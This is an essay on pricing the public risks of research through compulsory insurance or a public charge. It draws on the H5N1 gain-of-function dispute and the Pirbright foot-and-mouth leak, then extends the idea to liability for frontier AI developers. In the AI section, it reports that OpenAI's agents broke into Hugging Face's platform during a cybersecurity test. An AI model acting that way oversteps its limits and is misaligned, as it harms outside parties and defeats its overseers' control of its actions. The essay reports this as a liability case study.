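# Pricing the public risks of research as a model for AI liability

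## The dispute over virus experiments and the problem of costs that fall on others

Some scientific research carries a small chance of greatly harming people who have no part in it. A dangerous virus may escape from the laboratory that studies it, or someone may use the published results to build a weapon. The scientists and their funders get the credit if the work goes well, but a pandemic would affect everyone. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes putting a price on the risk and charging it to the research budget. The proposal came out of a dispute about bird flu and was intended for virus experiments, but later writers have applied it to the companies that build advanced AI.

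### The bird flu experiments and the funding pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people who catch it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of the virus they had altered so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the animals in which flu behaves most as it does in humans. This is gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that make a virus more transmissible or harmful in mammals. A US advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, first recommended that the journals publish the findings without the detailed methods. It later approved revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

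Defenders argued that the work showed whether H5N1 could evolve in nature into a strain that spreads between people, and that this knowledge would help health agencies spot such a strain early and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted those benefits. The bioethicist Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that these critics feared the papers would help someone make a weapon that could kill millions, and feared an escape from the laboratory just as much. Fouchier had called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", yet he had worked one step below the highest level of containment. Others replied that extra precautions, such as vaccinating the staff, made his laboratory as safe as one at the top level.

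Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, arguing that nature might produce such a virus anyway. The HIV researcher Simon Wain-Hobson responded with a list of open questions, including who would be responsible and who would pay compensation if the virus leaked and started an outbreak. Nobody had settled that question, according to the history in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022).

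In 2014 about 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control may have come into contact with live anthrax, a shipment of mild bird flu turned out to contain H5N1, and staff at a government laboratory found six forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these incidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories don't make mistakes. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted a review procedure for such proposals. The argument has since revived. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a move by the Trump administration to block federal funding for the research.

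### What the Gryphon study could and could not measure

To inform the new policy, the NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, on a contract that CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put at $1.1 million. Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) lists four things Gryphon had to assess: laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

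Analysts can quantify the risk of an accidental laboratory pandemic because it requires a series of events that they can estimate separately. They start with how often laboratory workers become infected, as Undark explains. They then estimate the odds that one infection starts a pandemic, which depend on how easily the virus spreads and where the laboratory is, and the number of deaths that would follow. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected number of deaths.

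Benefits have no such chain, because a scientist who could list the possible results of an experiment, with probabilities, would hardly need to do it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 1918 pandemic virus, which researchers rebuilt in 2005. Critics complained at the time that the promised benefits were vague, and years later the researchers argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. Gryphon described the benefits of gain-of-function research but did not try to quantify them. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) still found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research had led directly to vaccines.

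So the government had numbers for the risks but only a written description of the benefits. Even the numbers were weaker than Farquhar and colleagues imply when they credit Gryphon with a quantitative estimate of the risk. Two members of the Gryphon team, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), report in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but they could supply only the risk of an altered virus relative to its natural parent. Knowing that one strain is ten times as risky as another is of little use for pricing if nobody knows whether the lower risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

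The missing data were mostly about human error, which the team judged to be the largest part of accident risk. In one scenario, a person was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the team found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, and had to borrow the rest from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no standard system for recording laboratory accidents and, as far as the two could tell, no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that $5 million a year would do much to fill these gaps. If they are right, the figure is missing largely because nobody has paid for it, which is more hopeful than the situation on the benefit side.

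### Why deciders take too much risk

Economists call a cost an external cost, or externality, when it falls on people who did not choose the activity and are not compensated. When the harm is uncertain, the natural measure of that cost is the expected damage, which is the sum, over all harmful outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its cost.

Suppose that a laboratory is considering an experiment that will cost it $200,000 and that it values at $300,000. There is a 1 in 100 chance of a small leak that costs the neighbours $2 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak that costs the public $5 billion. The expected damage is

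$$\frac{1}{100}\times \$2{,}000{,}000+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times \$5{,}000{,}000{,}000=\$20{,}000+\$500{,}000=\$520{,}000.$$

If the laboratory bears none of this, it gains $100,000 and goes ahead, even though the experiment loses $420,000 when everyone is counted. Similarly, a $50,000 filter that halved the chance of the outbreak would spare the public $250,000 in expected damage, but the laboratory would pay for it and gain nothing. The prediction that people take too much risk when others bear the harm therefore covers both doing things that are not worth doing and doing worthwhile things with too little care.

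Real laboratories are not so indifferent, because their own staff would be the first to fall ill and scientists care about their reputations and about other people. Research also has external benefits, since most of the value of a discovery goes to people who did not pay for it, and a funder who ignored these benefits would support too little research. Farquhar and colleagues point out that funders already try to count these benefits when they judge scientific merit, but have much poorer tools for counting risks to outsiders.

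Unfairness is a separate objection. Selgelid counts it against a study if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if any harm would go uncompensated. This objection applies even when an experiment's total benefits exceed its total costs.

### The escape at Pirbright

The clearest real case is an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. British officials confirmed the disease on a farm in Surrey on 3 August 2007, and by the next day scientists had identified a strain held nowhere in the country except the laboratories at nearby Pirbright. Two organisations worked there. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health used small amounts of the virus in research, while Merial, a private company, grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine.

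The Institute and Merial both sent their liquid waste through a shared drainage system to a final treatment plant. A review panel under the biologist Brian Spratt concluded that live virus had most likely leaked from the old pipes on the way, and that contractors' vehicles had then carried it towards the farm. The panel could not tell whose virus it was, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from the Institute's at six. Spratt (2007) reports in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that people had worried about the pipes for several years. The Institute, Merial and Defra, the ministry that licensed the site, had discussed replacing them, but the work was never funded. Ministers denied that underinvestment was to blame, but a committee of MPs found Spratt's account more persuasive in UK Parliament's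 *Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Sixth Report*.

The disease reached eight farms. Officials had 2,160 animals killed and stopped the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain. A second official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), reports Defra's estimates that the outbreak cost the ministry £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million. The maximum fine for breaching the licence was £5,000.

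This looks like the neglected filter in the example, except that Defra had a say in decisions about the pipes and also bore about a third of the estimated cost, so some of the harm fell on those who made the decisions. But Anderson found that Defra's inspector knew live virus was probably entering the drains and trusted the final treatment to kill it, while senior managers did not know about the site's weaknesses. Bearing a cost has little effect on an organisation's choices if nobody who controls a budget knows how large the cost could be.

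### Why the law left most of the loss where it fell

Under a negligence rule, a driver who skids into a shop window pays for the damage only if she was driving carelessly, whereas under strict liability she pays however careful she was. A victim claiming negligence must prove fault, which is hard when the fault lies somewhere in a complicated organisation, or in a pipe that two organisations share.

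Surrey County Council considered a prosecution for breach of licence over the Pirbright foot-and-mouth outbreak but dropped it because it could not prove which laboratory was the source, as Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reported. Farquhar and colleagues write that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show negligence by a specific party, but compensation was a matter for the civil courts. Seven farmers whose animals had been culled received money in a settlement with the Institute and Merial, who admitted no liability, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth farmers win settlement*.

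Seven other farmers, some from as far away as Cumbria and Powys, had lost no animals to the cull but had lost income because they could not move or sell their stock. The High Court dismissed their claims in 2009. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), a summary from the barristers' chambers that represented the Institute, gives the reasoning. The judge assumed for the hearing that the laboratories had been negligent, but still held that they owed these farmers nothing, because the losses were purely financial or came only indirectly through the government's restrictions. If the farmers could recover, so could every haulier, slaughterhouse and auctioneer in the country. The judge in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, a case from the 1960s, had faced the same problem and listed idle transport contractors, dairymen short of milk and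 feed sellers without customers.

The farmers had also relied on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an old English rule that makes a landowner strictly liable for dangerous things that escape from the land. The judge applied the same limit there, so the farmers could not have recovered these losses even under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. To shift the cost of an outbreak back to its source, the law has to settle which losses can be recovered as well as who was at fault. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2009) called the decision reassuring for liability insurers, who pay only what their customers legally owe.

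Even if the court had allowed every claim, the Institute's budgeted income for 2007–08 would have covered less than a third of the livestock industry's losses. Anderson's figures put that income at about £31 million across both sites. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he could not pay the damages he would owe. A driver with £2,000 who causes an injury worth £500,000 can lose only the £2,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no more reason to be careful than if the injury were worth £2,000. This is one reason many countries make drivers buy insurance. Many universities cover accident risks out of their own assets, and Farquhar and colleagues regard these universities as judgment-proof in a catastrophe.

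Insurance can make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. A driver whose policy covers every scratch, for example, may park less carefully. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each claim. An institution without insurance may also take less care if it expects the state to pay for a disaster.

### Safety rules and the rare catastrophe

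Laboratories rely on detailed safety rules rather than lawsuits to keep them careful. Farquhar and colleagues accept that these rules work well when the danger is local, such as an infected technician or a small release nearby. For most of the history of biology, the danger was local. Local accidents happen often enough for people to learn from them, and the institution that writes the procedures employs many of the likely victims.

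In the worked example, though, the small leak accounts for only $20,000 of the $520,000. Rules that eliminated small leaks but did nothing about the outbreak would leave 96 per cent of the expected damage. Actual rules do somewhat better, because the gloves and air filters that protect a technician also help keep the virus from reaching the town. But they provide no way to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Ritterson and Casagrande note that biosafety levels depend on the characteristics of the organism and set no maximum for the risk of an experiment. Two projects at the same level can therefore satisfy the same rules even if one is far more likely to cause a pandemic.

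That judgement falls to others, who in practice have little training for it. British funders ask applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, so virologists have to assess risks without being experts in risk. The reviewers are seldom risk specialists either. Journals are a late and weak check. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, none reported having refused a paper on security grounds. Many of the funders' conditions also don't apply to privately funded work. Reviewers comparing grant applications can see the cost of staff and equipment, but the budgets don't include the risk of a pandemic.

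## The proposal: add the expected damage to the cost of the research

On 1 October 2014, about two weeks before the US funding pause, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed in *Effective policy?*, a set of notes on an online forum, that the law should require any laboratory whose research could cause a catastrophe to insure against the damage. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) made the idea more general in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*. They wanted every project that could cause a catastrophic accident to have an independent estimate of the expected damage, and they wanted that sum counted as part of the project's cost. The figure could come from insurance or from a public charge, where a state body estimates the damage and the laboratory pays that amount in advance. They didn't choose between the two, and kept both in the 2017 article.

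The experiment in the earlier example costs $200,000 and has an expected damage of $520,000. Under the proposal, the laboratory would apply for $720,000, and the reviewers would decide whether the science was worth that much. If the laboratory bought the $50,000 filter that halves the chance of an outbreak, the total would fall to $520,000, so the filter would now pay for itself.

### The steps of the argument

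The argument begins with the claim that the people who decide on risky research don't bear most of the harm. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Cotton-Barratt argues that scientists' horror at the thought of starting a pandemic isn't enough of a deterrent, because it doesn't grow in proportion to the death toll. An accident that killed five people would already ruin a scientist's career and leave them with terrible guilt. One that killed 500 million couldn't feel 100 million times worse, so the scientist isn't motivated to make it 100 million times less likely. An insurer with billions to lose stays sensitive to the size of a disaster over a much wider range.

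The next claim is that experts can put numbers on the risks of research but not on its benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, agree about the risks but think the benefits are easier to judge than they look, because nobody has to value an experiment in isolation. Scientists can compare it with what else the same money would do against flu, for instance in surveillance, and they make similar comparisons whenever they review grants. This helps the proposal, because reviewers with a fixed budget don't need to know what an experiment is worth in dollars, only whether it is better than whatever else $720,000 would buy.

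The proposal charges a laboratory for the harm it might do to strangers without paying it for the good, which may seem unfair. Cotton-Barratt replied in his notes that governments fund research because of that good, and that leaving the risk out subsidises dangerous research relative to safe research. This reply works for a university funded by grants, but a company that pays for its own experiments gets no such funding, so the price might deter it from some work worth doing.

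A charge would also leave less money for research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend raising funding for the life sciences to compensate, since the government already pays for disasters and would just be paying earlier. The extra money would have to go into the general funding pool, because if a funder refunded each laboratory's premium, a risky project would again cost the laboratory no more than a safe one.

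### The price of a year's work on dangerous flu

None of the three documents contains an actual price, but one can derive a rough one from Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had recorded four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection starts a pandemic at 5 to 60 per cent. That makes the chance of a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory works on a transmissible, virulent flu strain. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and they assumed that the strain would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. They arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They print 2 million as the lowest death toll of a pandemic, but their inputs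 give about 17 million, and only the larger number fits the 2,000.)

The 2016 authors would turn deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Assume that figure. The price of a laboratory-year is then

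$$2{,}000\times \$10\text{ million}=\$20\text{ billion}$$

at the low end and $14 trillion at the high end.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident records and got a chance tens of millions of times smaller. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as less than one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for the airtight cabinets, training and other precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory, by about three for vaccination and by five for antiviral drugs. He then cut the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread a hundredfold because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, another hundredfold for quarantine, and by half because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. With ten people working there, he expected an infection to spread further less than once in 33 billion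 years.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per year | Price at $10 million a death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million | $14 trillion |
| Fouchier, low | 1 in 400 billion | 0.00004 | about $400 |
| Fouchier, high | 1 in 33 billion | 0.04 | about $420,000 |

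The Fouchier rows use Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls of 17 million and 1.4 billion. Fouchier considers tolls like these unrealistic, so his own price would be even lower. The value assigned to a life affects the price much less than the probability does. Most victims would live in poorer countries, where economists usually find lower values, but even at $1 million per death, the lowest price from Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would be $2 billion.

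Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected that several of Fouchier's factors were arbitrary. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent a year, which isn't far below the 0.2 per cent they had used. Their best point was about three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control in 2014, in which staff took dangerous material out of the containment laboratory without realising what it was. Cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine fail together in such a case, because the person who catches the virus works somewhere else. Fouchier multiplied the factors for his safeguards as if they would fail independently, so his price of a few hundred dollars isn't credible, whether or not $20 billion is right.

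The higher estimate has weaknesses too, as its authors admit. It uses an average over many laboratories, some with poorer containment than Fouchier's, and a strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The doubt about ferrets complicates the plan to have risk experts price the risk while scientists judge the benefits. If ferret-adapted strains are mostly harmless to humans, the experiments are safer but also less useful for identifying dangerous natural strains. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of the strains would be dangerous in people. The risk would fall to a quarter of the estimate, which they think is still far too high, and health officials relying on the results would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four. Risk assessors and grant reviewers would both have to judge how well ferrets stand in for people, and the plan doesn't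 require their judgments to agree.

Gryphon's figures give a middle estimate, although its team had little confidence in their absolute values. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 article, Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such US research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, and the deaths from an escaped natural flu strain at 4 to 80 million. Multiplying these gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, or $800 million to $800 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention 18 NIH projects that the pause might cover. The lowest price, spread over those projects, is about $44 million each.

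So the scheme leaves the choice to scientists only if the price is roughly the size of a research grant. A price of $20 billion would amount to a ban because no funder would pay it, and nobody would notice a price of $400. Farquhar and colleagues defend the method by arguing that even a very uncertain estimate is better in the open than hidden in somebody's judgement. The exchange over ferrets supports them to some extent, because anyone can see that Fouchier's two reductions of a hundredfold each account for a factor of 10,000 in the gap, and can ask what evidence supports them.

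### Compulsory insurance

Under the insurance route, lawmakers classify the research as inherently dangerous, which makes the laboratory strictly liable. They also decide which losses count. The laboratory then has to find an insurer, who examines the project and sets a premium. The laboratory includes this premium in its grant application. If the virus escapes, the insurer pays the victims up to a legal limit.

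The size of the premium depends heavily on which losses the law covers. Farquhar and colleagues would include damage to health but suggest that lawmakers might leave out effects such as lost tourism. Cotton-Barratt's notes used Pirbright as the example of a laboratory that might have taken more care if it had been liable. He notes that most of the damage there came through barriers to trade. A law that covered only health would therefore have added almost nothing to Pirbright's premium.

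The insurance has to be compulsory because many universities could not pay the damages from a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a university which covers all its own risks may never ask what a particular project could cost, whereas an insurer has to. The insurer might require the highest level of containment, or genetic changes that make a laboratory strain spread less easily between people. It would also have a financial reason to find out which precautions work.

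The main attraction of this route is that insurers have a reason to price the risk accurately, since they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. But they also face what economists call the winner's curse. If five insurers estimate the same risk and the laboratory picks the lowest price, the winner is probably the one who underestimated the risk most. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to know this and add a margin. The estimates in the table are so far apart that it's hard to say how large the margin should be, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would give an insurer hardly any claims to learn from.

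If premiums rise after an accident, laboratories have a reason to hide accidents. One suggestion in the proposal is to forbid insurers to raise the premium for a reported accident. But insurers then couldn't use some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless, and would have to rely on inspections of equipment and procedures. A separate legal duty to report would help. The NIH already requires institutions to report significant accidents in research with genetically modified material. A draft from August 2026 (NIH 2026) would extend the NIH's rules to natural disease agents and require a report of any incident at the two highest levels of containment, including a potential exposure. But laboratories can only report accidents they notice, and Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their staff for past infections.

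Insurers might also refuse to take part. No functioning market existed in 2017, and Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the market would be small, so an insurer might spend more on modelling the risk than it could earn. They think the state could subsidise the models, and note that insurers already cover terrorism, which is also hard to predict. The second is that a bad pandemic would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

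### The nuclear precedent and the liability cap

Nuclear power faced the same two difficulties in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the Act made operators of nuclear plants strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Later amendments added a second layer. If an accident costs more than the operator's own policy covers, all operators must contribute to a shared pool, which Farquhar and colleagues put at more than $10 billion in 2017. The law limits how much the industry owes for damage.

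The operators promise to pay into the pool only after an accident, when the whole industry might be in trouble. The paper suggests that catastrophe bonds might be safer because their buyers hand over the money beforehand. It also warns that protecting operators from the largest losses can encourage them to take too much risk.

Cotton-Barratt's notes already proposed a cap, perhaps in the billions of dollars. He expected a large one to make laboratories suitably cautious even though the insurer would not bear the very worst losses. Some invented figures show how much a cap can leave out. Suppose that a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost is

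$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times \$10\text{ trillion}=\$1\text{ billion a year}.$$

If the law caps liability at $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout is only

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times \$10\text{ billion}=\$1\text{ million a year}.$$

Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the fair premium is $1 million, which leaves 99.9 per cent of the expected damage unpriced. Suppose a $50 million safety system would halve the chance of disaster. It would spare the public $500 million a year in expected damage but save the laboratory only $500,000 in premiums, so the laboratory wouldn't buy it. Raising the cap to $100 billion would still leave 99 per cent unpriced, and the system would still cost the laboratory more than it saved in premiums.

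A capped insurer also has no reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once the damage passes the cap. It would give too small a discount for a measure that made an outbreak less likely, and none for one that held the damage to $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. A cap can still do some good, since $1 million a year is more than laboratories pay now and might be enough to get the drains repaired. But it can't make the budget show the full cost, which was the proposal's main promise. Farquhar and colleagues accept that regulators would have to deal with the most extreme risks.

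### The public charge

With a public charge, the state estimates the expected damage instead of an insurer. It commissions an assessment of each kind of dangerous work, converts the expected deaths into money, and collects that sum before the work starts. The money could go to the agencies that would respond to an outbreak. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Cotton-Barratt accepted a comparison with a carbon tax. He also suggested that a research council might receive the money, so that the charge would move funds from riskier to safer science without reducing total research funding.

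The charge doesn't need a cap, because no private company has to fund a payout. In the example above, the state could bill the laboratory for the full $1 billion. The charge can also cover misuse, which insurance handles badly. If terrorists followed a method from a published paper, a court would have to trace the attack to that paper and then decide whether its authors should pay. Cotton-Barratt's notes avoided this problem by making laboratories liable only for simple, direct consequences, such as the release of a virus they had made, whether by accident or on purpose. Gryphon thought the risks of misuse that it examined were at least as large as those of accidents, so this rule could leave much of the risk unpriced. With a charge, each laboratory pays in advance for the risk it adds, and nobody has to work out afterwards which one was responsible. The state would still need an estimate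 of the expected damage from misuse, and Gryphon never put a figure on the risk from published information.

The weakness is that no one in the state body loses money when its estimate is wrong. When Cotton-Barratt posted his notes, a commenter objected that politics would distort any such scheme. Officials might crush unpopular research by declaring it dangerous, with nuclear power and genetically modified crops as likely targets, or they might let established institutions carry too little cover. Cotton-Barratt replied that this was a large part of his reason for preferring insurance to direct regulation, because somebody will insure research cheaply if it is really safe. That is a decent answer to the worry about unpopular research as long as insurers compete. It doesn't answer the worry about established institutions, because politicians would still set the cap and decide which losses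 count. The reply also doesn't apply to the charge, which he and his co-authors added later and concede could become politicised.

Both routes could drive research abroad if only some countries adopted them. Farquhar and colleagues think many researchers would stay because they want to work at the best laboratories. They also suggest that leading journals could agree to require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. Journals have been reluctant to judge the dangers of a paper, but checking a certificate is much easier. Scientists who need the publication would then have to think about insurance before starting their research. The requirement wouldn't affect companies or military laboratories that don't plan to publish. It's also unclear who could claim after an outbreak that crossed borders. Wiblin asked whether foreigners could sue a British laboratory, and Cotton-Barratt said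 that international law was outside his expertise and that the idea was still preliminary.

### US policy in 2026

No country appears to have made its laboratories insure against a pandemic or pay a charge for the risk of one. The United States has instead barred federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, the benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and nobody should do it "in any circumstance". Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that make research dangerous in this sense, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. The last of these rules out rebuilding the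 1918 virus, the proposal's own example of research whose benefits appeared only years later.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a government board will review proposals that may fall under the ban, and that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), adds that offenders could lose their federal funding and go without new life-science grants for five years, and that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. In the same report, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, says the policy could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and training.

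Farquhar and colleagues had argued against fixed rules of this kind, because more important research justifies more risk. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are even roughly right, a ban and a surcharge would have similar effects on the most dangerous flu experiments, since hardly any experiment could justify a $20 billion surcharge. The effects differ more for work near the edge of the ban's definition, where a project just inside gets no federal money and one just outside pays nothing for its remaining risk. The ban also doesn't cover research without federal support. A working group is to consider what to do about privately funded laboratories. An insurance requirement could have covered them from the start, because it would apply regardless of who funded the work.

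## Carrying the idea over to developers of frontier AI

In 2016 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that other fields could probably adopt their method with fairly simple changes. The one documented link to AI is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a long report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI. It raises the question of whether governments should hold developers liable for misuse and how else one might price the resulting costs to outsiders, and a footnote there cites the 2017 article. The link is weak, since the question takes up one line of an appendix and Farquhar was one of the report's many authors.

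The detailed proposals came later and drew on other work. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, cites a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, drew on nuclear insurance and Weil's work, and neither of his two 2024 papers cites the 2017 article. Economists have long recommended charging people for the harm they cause others, so several writers could easily have reached the same idea separately.

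### How a developer differs from a laboratory

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and it has no grant reviewer. In the laboratory example, reviewers with no stake in the experiment decided whether it was worth $720,000. In a company, managers and investors compare the cost with the revenue they expect. They can respond to a price as well as any reviewer can, but without one they make the same mistake as the laboratory. Interviewed by Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, the expected damage is

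$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 8\text{ billion}\times \$10\text{ million}=\$80\text{ billion}.$$

The company would take this bet even though the damage exceeds its gain by $30 billion.

The 2017 proposal also relied on the claim that experts can put numbers on the risks of research but not on its benefits. For AI, nearly the reverse is true. Customers pay for AI, which gives much of the benefit a market price, and Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, thinks that developers and their customers capture most of it. The worst risks of AI have no accident record. Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from records of laboratory infections, though Fouchier drew a very different answer from the same records. The case for dividing the work between risk experts and scientists is therefore much weaker for AI. This leaves the simpler argument that whoever creates a risk should pay for it.

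Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that every policy against AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if nobody writes it down. That is true, but a safety rule only needs an estimate good enough to show the rule is worth its cost, whereas a price has to be roughly right. It's also unclear how much liability changes behaviour, even in biology. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, a report for the research institute RAND, describe the existing knowledge as limited.

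Much of the harm from AI may come from misuse, which was already the hard case for laboratories. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. He doesn't think liability can reach longer causal chains. If rivals learned from Meta's release and began to catch up with the leading company, that company might rush and cause an accident, but no court would make Meta pay for it.

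### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a cybersecurity test on its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards.

This incident is the closest AI parallel to the Pirbright leak, because the harm came from a test and fell on an outsider. Unlike at Pirbright, where nobody could prove which laboratory was the source, everyone knows whose agents were involved, but who will pay has not been settled.

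California alleges poor safeguards, and Weil explained to Filan why such fault is hard to prove. The person suing has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. Courts also rarely ask whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary. Product liability law would not help much either, because it applies to things a business sells, and a developer may cause harm with a system it uses only internally. Under strict liability, a victim would mainly have to show that the agents caused the loss.

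Compulsory insurance would not be enough without such a rule. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments to the state, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), that premiums stop tracking risk if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause. If the duty to insure began only when a company released a system, it could also miss an accident during testing. Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, would require cover for training as well as for release.

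Even if a court awarded Hugging Face every dollar it lost, OpenAI would pay only for the harm that occurred. If the same agents could have done something far worse, OpenAI would pay nothing for that risk.

### Strict liability up to a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes borrowing most of the nuclear arrangement. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim from the developer but not from the businesses that use its models. The law would cap the liability and make developers insure against it. Trout's reasons include the winner's curse, which here applies to the developers themselves. The most successful company is likely to be one that badly underestimated the danger, and its premium would be based on an insurer's estimate instead of its own.

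He defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above the company's worth, backed by insurance, increases the sum at stake. He also doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks they would barely increase their spending on safety and would instead cut back their activity.

Trout gives no data for this. Even if he is right, it's a weak reason for a cap, because doing less may be the most important precaution. Weil told Filan that a developer who sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should wait six months for better safety tools. He rejects the nuclear model for a similar reason. Engineers know how to build a safe power station, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

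Trout and Weil also disagree about how policy should account for AI's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Trout thinks these benefits justify keeping premiums affordable, while Weil would rather subsidise the useful kinds of AI directly. Weil's approach seems better targeted, since a cap gives the largest hidden subsidy to whichever developer takes the largest risks.

At $10 million a life, $200 billion would compensate for 20,000 deaths. Trout leaves larger losses to the government.

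### Extra damages for near misses

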